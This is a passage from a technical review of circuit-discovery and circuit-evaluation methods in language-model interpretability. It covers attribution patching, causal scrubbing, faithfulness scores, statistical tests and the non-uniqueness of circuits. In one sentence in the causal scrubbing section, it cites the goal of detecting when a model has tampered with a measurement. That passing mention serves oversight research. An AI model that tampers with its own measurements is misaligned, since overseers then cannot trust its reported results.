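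In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, AtP* found the most important components with less computation than the alternatives, including plain attribution patching in many cases. The remedy for cancellation helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because the cancellations tended to differ from prompt to prompt. They recommend using the estimates to decide which components to patch first. Patching then shows which components the estimates overrated, but it misses important ones that were ranked too low to be patched. They therefore patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

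### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component. They wrote the error as the second-order term plus a remainder:

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here δ is the change in the activation, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to that activation. H depends on all the later computation that the change affects. For MLP neurons, Zhang and Wang compared the curvature in H with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. H's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, larger than the errors without correction.

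Their reliability score divides the size of the second-order term, which the original estimate neglects, by the size of that estimate. In the a² example, the score is 1 / 2 = 0.5. A score near 1 means the error could be about as large as the estimate. On Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

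The correction adds the second-order term to the estimate. A program can compute this term without building the whole matrix H, by differentiating the gradient once more in the direction of δ. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split the patch into several smaller steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

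| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

On the names task, the five-step correction removes most of the error in two of the three models. On factual recall, it barely helps, and the largest model tested still has an error of 57%. The one-step version doubled the error on Pythia-410M because the patch was so large that the correction overshot.

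The correction makes the method slower because each head needs its own second-order term. The reliability score uses the same term, so a researcher who has computed the score can make the one-step correction without extra computation. The score is more useful for deciding where to add steps. Zhang and Wang describe AtP* as a local repair that misses the main source of error, but they left it out of their comparison because it works on different units. AtP*'s treatment of attention is exact for the step it covers, so the criticism may apply less to it than to corrections for single neurons.

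Better estimates changed which heads ranked highest. Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small, one of the Previous Token Heads in the names circuit, ranks 7th by its true effect. Attribution patching ranked it 27th, and the correction raised it to 12th.

### Comparing the methods

Most of these papers used their own tasks and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a common benchmark from four tasks and four language models. They score each method's circuits at many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, so that a lucky choice of size can't decide the outcome. At each size, faithfulness is the share of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers, measured from the level with everything ablated. Two scores summarise the resulting curve:

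- Circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. A perfect score is 0, and circuits lose points for doing better than the model as well as worse.
- Circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. It can exceed 1, because a circuit that omits the negative heads can outperform the full model.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on this benchmark in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The table compares two of the entries with earlier methods on the private test set. The ensemble averages the scores of three attribution methods and a learned mask over the edges. The stable-edge method drops edges whose scores change sign between samples of the prompts, and controls the share of edges with positive scores. EAP-IG (activations) is a slower variant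 that blends activations inside the network instead of embeddings.

| Method | CMD: names, GPT-2 small | CMD: names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CPR: names, GPT-2 small | CPR: names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG (embeddings) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.82 | 1.63 |
| Ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
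| Stable edges | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |

On GPT-2 small, every method except random choice has nearly the same CMD, so this score no longer separates them on the field's favourite example. Qwen shows a clear gain from EAP to EAP-IG. The newer entries improve mainly on CPR, where a score of 2.43 means that the ensemble's circuits had, on average, well over twice the model's own logit difference. Such circuits are useful for finding components that promote the answer, but they describe poorly what the model does. The newer methods can also do poorly on other tasks. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, the stable-edge method had a CMD of 0.45, against 0.14 for EAP-IG with blended embeddings.

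The results don't show whether attribution patching finds the right edges better than ACDC, because neither set of published scores includes ACDC. Mueller and colleagues did test exact activation patching of single edges. It had the best CMD for the names task in GPT-2 small, 0.02, but scored 0.49 in Qwen. They also trained a small model to implement a known circuit for the names task, so they could check the edges directly. Exact patching had an AUC of 0.28 there, below the 0.44 of random scores, while plain EAP reached 0.73 and EAP-IG with blended activations reached 0.81. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did poorly because it needs so much compute that they had to use fewer prompts. Like EAP, it also scores each edge with all the others intact, so it can miss edges that matter only in combination. ACDC tests each edge after making its earlier cuts, so its results could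 be quite different.

The direct evidence against ACDC is therefore that attribution patching did better in two of Syed and colleagues' three comparisons, which were judged against handmade circuits. The evidence that attribution patching is faster is much stronger. It seems safer to use attribution patching to narrow the search and then apply exact patching to the remaining candidates, and the combined run on the Python task supports this.

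All these searches start from scratch for each behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train a single policy to prune edges in GPT-2 small on twelve variants of three tasks. Without further training, the policy found fairly faithful circuits for seven new behaviours, such as choosing the right pronoun for a name. But it started from the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranked highest, and its circuits were larger and took more computation to find than those from a separate search for each behaviour.

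### From heads to features and neurons

A list of attention heads and MLP layers is a coarse description, since one MLP layer can contribute to many unrelated behaviours. Attribution patching made it practical to search over much smaller units. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks trained to approximate a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. The approximation is imperfect, so these circuits can also include error terms for what the features miss.

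Researchers had turned to such features because they believed individual neurons were too entangled to give small circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on Marks and colleagues' benchmark for subject-verb agreement, where the model has to prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", for example. They found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control the choice.

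Part of the difference came from where they measured. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP layer's output vector, in which each coordinate mixes the contributions of many neurons. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations, before this mixing, and needed about 100 times fewer units. They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which treats attention weights and other nonlinear parts of the network as constants during the backward pass. RelP needs one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients used ten.

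Mean-ablating all but about 200 neurons chosen with RelP preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating just those 200 removed nearly all of it. Sparse features did about equally well, but they require an extra network and introduce its errors. The neuron circuit contains only MLP neurons, so it doesn't explain how attention heads carry the subject's number past intervening words, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Arora and colleagues also studied prompts that require the model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for particular steps, such as mapping the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering those neurons' activations.

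## Testing circuits: causal scrubbing, faithfulness and uniqueness

A faithfulness score tests the choice of heads in a circuit, but not the description of what each head does. Wang and colleagues could have described every head in the names circuit wrongly and still measured the same 87%. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in 2022, tests the choice of heads and their descriptions together.

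### Making every swap the hypothesis allows

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing has three parts: the model's computational graph, a smaller graph of steps that a person can understand, and a map that pairs each step with a node in the model. According to the hypothesis, any part of the model without a counterpart in the smaller graph is unimportant.

Redwood Research illustrates this with a model that receives three numbers and answers true or false. The hypothesis is that node A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, node B checks whether the second does, and node D gives true if either check succeeds. The third number and another node, C, don't matter. The first number exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the hypothesis is right, swapping A's activation between runs on these inputs shouldn't change the model's answer. D's activation can be swapped too, because at least one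 check succeeds for each input. B's can't, because the second number exceeds 3 only in the first input. C's activation can come from any input.

The algorithm makes all the permitted swaps at once, working backwards from the output:

1. Pick a random input as the reference.
2. For each important node that feeds the output, pick a random input that gives the matching step in the small graph the same value as the reference does. This input becomes that node's own reference.
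3. For all the unimportant nodes that feed the output, pick one random input and use their activations on it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for whatever feeds each important node, until reaching the model's input.
5. Compute the output from the resulting mixture and record the loss, a measure of the model's error.
6. Repeat with many references and compare the average loss with the original model's.

If the reference is (5, 6, 7), the algorithm might pick (8, 0, 4) for D. A then gets an input whose first number exceeds 3, such as (9, 1, 2), and B gets one whose second number does not exceed 3, such as (1, 2, 6). A also receives random second and third numbers, since only the first should affect it. The model should still answer true, although no single input would produce this combination of activations.

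The method is slow because it treats every path through the small graph separately, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. For that reason, Miller and colleagues left this kind of test out of their ablation experiments.

Redwood Research first applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The researchers thought that two heads check whether the sequence opens correctly and has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, while a third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. This account recovered 88% of the model's performance when they added details of how the first two heads get their information, and 84% when they added details for the third head instead. With both sets of details, it recovered 72%. The full hypothesis can fail in more ways because it permits more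 swaps, with up to 51 different inputs in one run.

The second test was on induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP layers. The textbook account, in which these heads rely on a previous-token head in the first layer, recovered only 35% on web text where induction is likely to help. The score rose to 86% after the researchers revised the account to let the induction heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, let their queries and values use some first-layer output, and include three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. The textbook account therefore left out much of what the model was doing, and the researchers used the score to find some of it.

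The meaning of 72% is less clear. For the parenthesis model, 100% is the original loss and 0% is the loss after shuffling the labels. A confident model with shuffled labels has a far higher loss than a model that gives every sequence the same probability of being balanced, so 0% is a very low baseline. Even the version that recovered 72% had a higher loss than this uniform model. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, wrote a few months after publication that he had been wrong to think he knew what the percentages meant. He couldn't tell whether a low score meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with minor omissions.

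### False hypotheses that pass

Causal scrubbing tests only which inputs a node treats alike. Suppose that in the dataset, every first number above 3 is even and every other first number is odd. The hypothesis that A checks whether the first number is even then permits the same swaps as the correct hypothesis, that A checks whether it is above 3, so the two get the same score.

A hypothesis can also pass because it leaves something out. In the names task, if a hypothesis omits the negative heads, the algorithm can replace their activations with random ones. Those heads normally lower performance, so replacing their activations raises it, and this gain can hide a loss from another omission.

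Random swaps can make a model less noisy. Suppose two components each add an error of +1 or −1, always with the same sign, so their total error is +2 or −2. If the hypothesis allows the algorithm to sample the two components separately, their errors cancel half the time. The scrubbed model then does better than it should, because the hypothesis leaves out the correlation.

Redwood Research proposed having an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the score most. For example, if a hypothesis had passed only because it ignored the negative heads, adding them would expose this. The correlated features are harder to handle, because the adversary would need data in which they are not correlated.

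### Whether faithful explanations are possible

Shlegeris later reviewed the work in the comments on the original post. He concluded that interpretability research won't produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy ones, and wrote, "I think that no such explanation has ever been produced." He considered the method's main contribution to be its negative results, including mediocre results for the names circuit, and said they had helped persuade the team to abandon interpretability. He thinks few others adopted causal scrubbing because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad, which he believes they deserve. He recommends judging work on model internals by whether it helps with a practical task, such as detecting when a model has tampered with a measurement.

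A commenter in the same thread agreed that low scores had discouraged people from using the method, but pointed to successes on small models. The commenter had tested an account of how a toy network does modular arithmetic, and it held up quite well. Shlegeris's claim excludes toy models, so this result doesn't contradict it. Another commenter asked whether he would be as pessimistic about unlabelled circuits like the ones ACDC finds, which identify the important edges without explaining them. Someone else replied that they took his claim to be about explanations humans can fully understand, and that they had no strong opinion about unlabelled circuits. On that reading, a circuit could be faithful even if nobody can say what all its parts do.

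### What a faithfulness score depends on

Scores for unlabelled circuits also have problems. The names circuit scored 87% when the test was run in one particular way, and Miller and colleagues varied how it was run.

| Original choice | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| ablate nodes | ablate edges | much higher |
| mean ablation | resample ablation | lower, clearly so only for nodes |
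| distinguish token positions | treat all positions alike | lower |
| average over a few prompts per template | average over more prompts | higher |
| percentage of the average logit differences | average of each prompt's percentage | much higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and token positions, so the test that best fits their hypothesis ablates edges at specific positions. This test gave a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Some other versions of the test gave scores below zero on some prompts. With a different test, Wang and colleagues might have trusted the circuit less or included different edges.

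The percentage a circuit recovers can change a lot depending on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. In an invented example, the model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. The averages are 2.25 and 2, so the circuit recovers 89%. If we calculate the percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Prompts on which the model barely prefers either name can produce very large percentages, and Miller and colleagues found a few in the tens of thousands.

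Even without these outliers, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. Scores were higher when the subject came before the indirect object. An average near 100% can therefore combine scores well above 100% on some prompts with scores well below it on others. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

### When the correct circuit is known

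A model whose circuit is known in advance might settle which test is right. Tracr provides such models by compiling a short program directly into the weights of a small transformer, with no training. Miller and colleagues studied one that outputs, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". The disputed edge runs from the input to the model's only active attention head, which uses only the token's position from that edge.

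Token positions are the same for every prompt, so resample ablation replaces the positional information with an identical copy, and cutting the edge that carries it does no harm. Zero ablation destroys the information and breaks the model. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, even though the program and the weights are the same.

Conmy and colleagues counted the edge as correct but searched with resample ablation, so ACDC and two other algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues matched the reference circuit to the ablation and adapted the two other algorithms to work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly. The same mismatch could affect the AUC scores on the names task, where the reference circuit came from mean ablation but ACDC used resample ablation. Some of ACDC's apparent errors there may therefore come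 from the difference in ablation method.

Miller and colleagues conclude that defining a circuit requires choosing an ablation and a measure as well as a set of prompts. For the names task, they suggest zero ablation to include the mechanism that recognises that a name should come next, and mean ablation to study only the choice of name. This seems right, but it makes a faithfulness score hard to interpret without knowing the exact procedure, and the seven earlier studies they reviewed all used different procedures.

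### Statistical tests of six circuits

A score of 87% also needs something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), turned the usual requirements into statistical tests. The three strictest are:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher.
- Independence: after removing the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
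- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and then cut an edge from each.

They applied the tests to two compiled Tracr models and four circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled models | pass | pass | pass |
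| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Names | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test, while the circuits that passed at least one came from smaller models. Failing the equivalence test isn't very surprising, because a circuit that recovers 87% of the logit difference on average will probably do worse than the full model on most prompts. The minimality failures are more informative, because Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges in the Greater-Than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the names circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

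The results were much better when they compared the circuits with random ones. The names and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four hand-made circuits did more damage than removing a random set of the same size from the rest of the model. The circuits clearly included important parts of the model, even if their boundaries were wrong.

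Oddly, in the removal test for names and Greater-Than, removing the circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This happened when the ablation used activations from a corrupted prompt, but not with zero ablation, so the damage depends partly on what the ablation inserts. The passes on equivalence and independence are also weaker evidence than the failures, because a circuit passes these tests when the data don't show a difference, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

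### Different circuits with the same function

None of these tests checks whether another circuit would do equally well. Chen, Jin and colleagues, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), call circuits non-unique if two different ones are both faithful within a chosen tolerance. This definition is easy to satisfy, since adding one useless edge to a faithful circuit makes a second one. Their stronger version also requires the two circuits to have little overlap, measured as the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges across both.

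Makou and colleagues tested the extent of this in practice. In their copying task, the prompt contains five random words, a target word and ten distractors, then repeats the first five words, and the model has to produce the target. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they used four bands of word frequency and a mixed control, with three runs each on freshly drawn words, which gave 75 circuits.

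The circuits differed a lot even for the same type of prompt. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band overlapped by 0.39 on average, and two from different bands by 0.37. This small difference was statistically reliable in every model, and rarer words tended to produce larger circuits. Someone who ran ACDC once per band could easily have concluded that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

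Makou and colleagues found little support for that conclusion when they tested what the circuits do:

- Edges that ACDC had selected for only one band helped with the other bands 81% to 97% as much as with their own.
- Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters.
- The researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from another prompt. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, whether or not the words came from the same band.

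However, whole circuits weren't always interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on prompts with common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were only 72% accurate on prompts with rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the smaller size of the circuits from the more common bands. Their explanation is plausible because the pattern mostly reversed on a second task, subject-verb agreement, where rare words didn't produce larger circuits.

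Keeping only the edges found in all five conditions was too strict. That core recovered 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Keeping every outgoing edge of each component in the core raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Testing the reported components with all their connections intact can therefore make a badly incomplete circuit look faithful. The bias can also go the other way, since testing edges raised the score of the names circuit.

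A method that never finds differences in function would produce the same negative result, so Makou and colleagues built a case where the mechanisms differ. They trained ten small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token: copy a word from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six of the models, ablation confirmed that copying needed the later attention heads and using the table needed the later MLP layers. The same procedure then found circuits that overlapped by 0.79 within a rule and 0.21 between rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other, so the procedure can detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

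The study covers one family of models, two simple tasks and one kind of variation in the prompts, and relies mainly on ACDC. ACDC keeps or removes each edge at all token positions at once, so the test could miss two bands using the same edge at different positions. It is also unclear how much of the variety in circuits comes from the model itself. ACDC could be choosing arbitrarily among interchangeable edges, or the model could contain several complete routes to the answer. Makou and colleagues regard the second explanation as possible but unproven. Ablating several of the circuits in the same model would be a more direct test.

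### One circuit for different mechanisms

Two tasks can use the same heads and layers but rely on different neurons inside them, so a shared circuit doesn't necessarily mean a shared mechanism. Li and Subramani, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), compared circuits for different tasks and found that the overlap depends on the size of the units. When they used EAP-IG to select whole components in Gemma-2 models, any two tasks' circuits had an overlap of at least 0.62, and the circuits for the names task and Boolean logic were identical. Circuits made of neurons had an overlap of at most 0.19, except for two closely related sets of multiple-choice questions.

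Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed that a search can also merge two mechanisms. Their two tasks were addition and entity binding, in which a model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with prompts from each task separately and with an equal mixture of both, keeping the top 5% of edges each time. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 matches the full model.

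| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture scored as well as the separate circuits, or better, so one could not tell from its scores that it combined two mechanisms. The combination was visible in its edges, of which 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. In a real study, the researcher would assume that all the prompts belonged to one task, and so would have no separate circuits to compare with.

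Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of the prompts and tested whether a circuit from one version worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts asking for the first object, but only 0.27 on prompts asking for the eighth.

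The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, because one-way transfer could mean only that one version needs everything the other does and a bit more. Rai and colleagues allowed for random variation in the test prompts, but not for the variation between repeated searches that Makou and colleagues found. That variation probably doesn't explain the largest failures, because the circuits from those searches had nearly the same accuracy on one another's prompts.

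As a remedy, Rai and colleagues first group the prompts by which edges have high attribution scores on each one, then find a circuit for each group. The grouping separated mixed tasks perfectly and largely separated the versions in the seven clearest pairs. For the other pairs, the circuits weren't consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.
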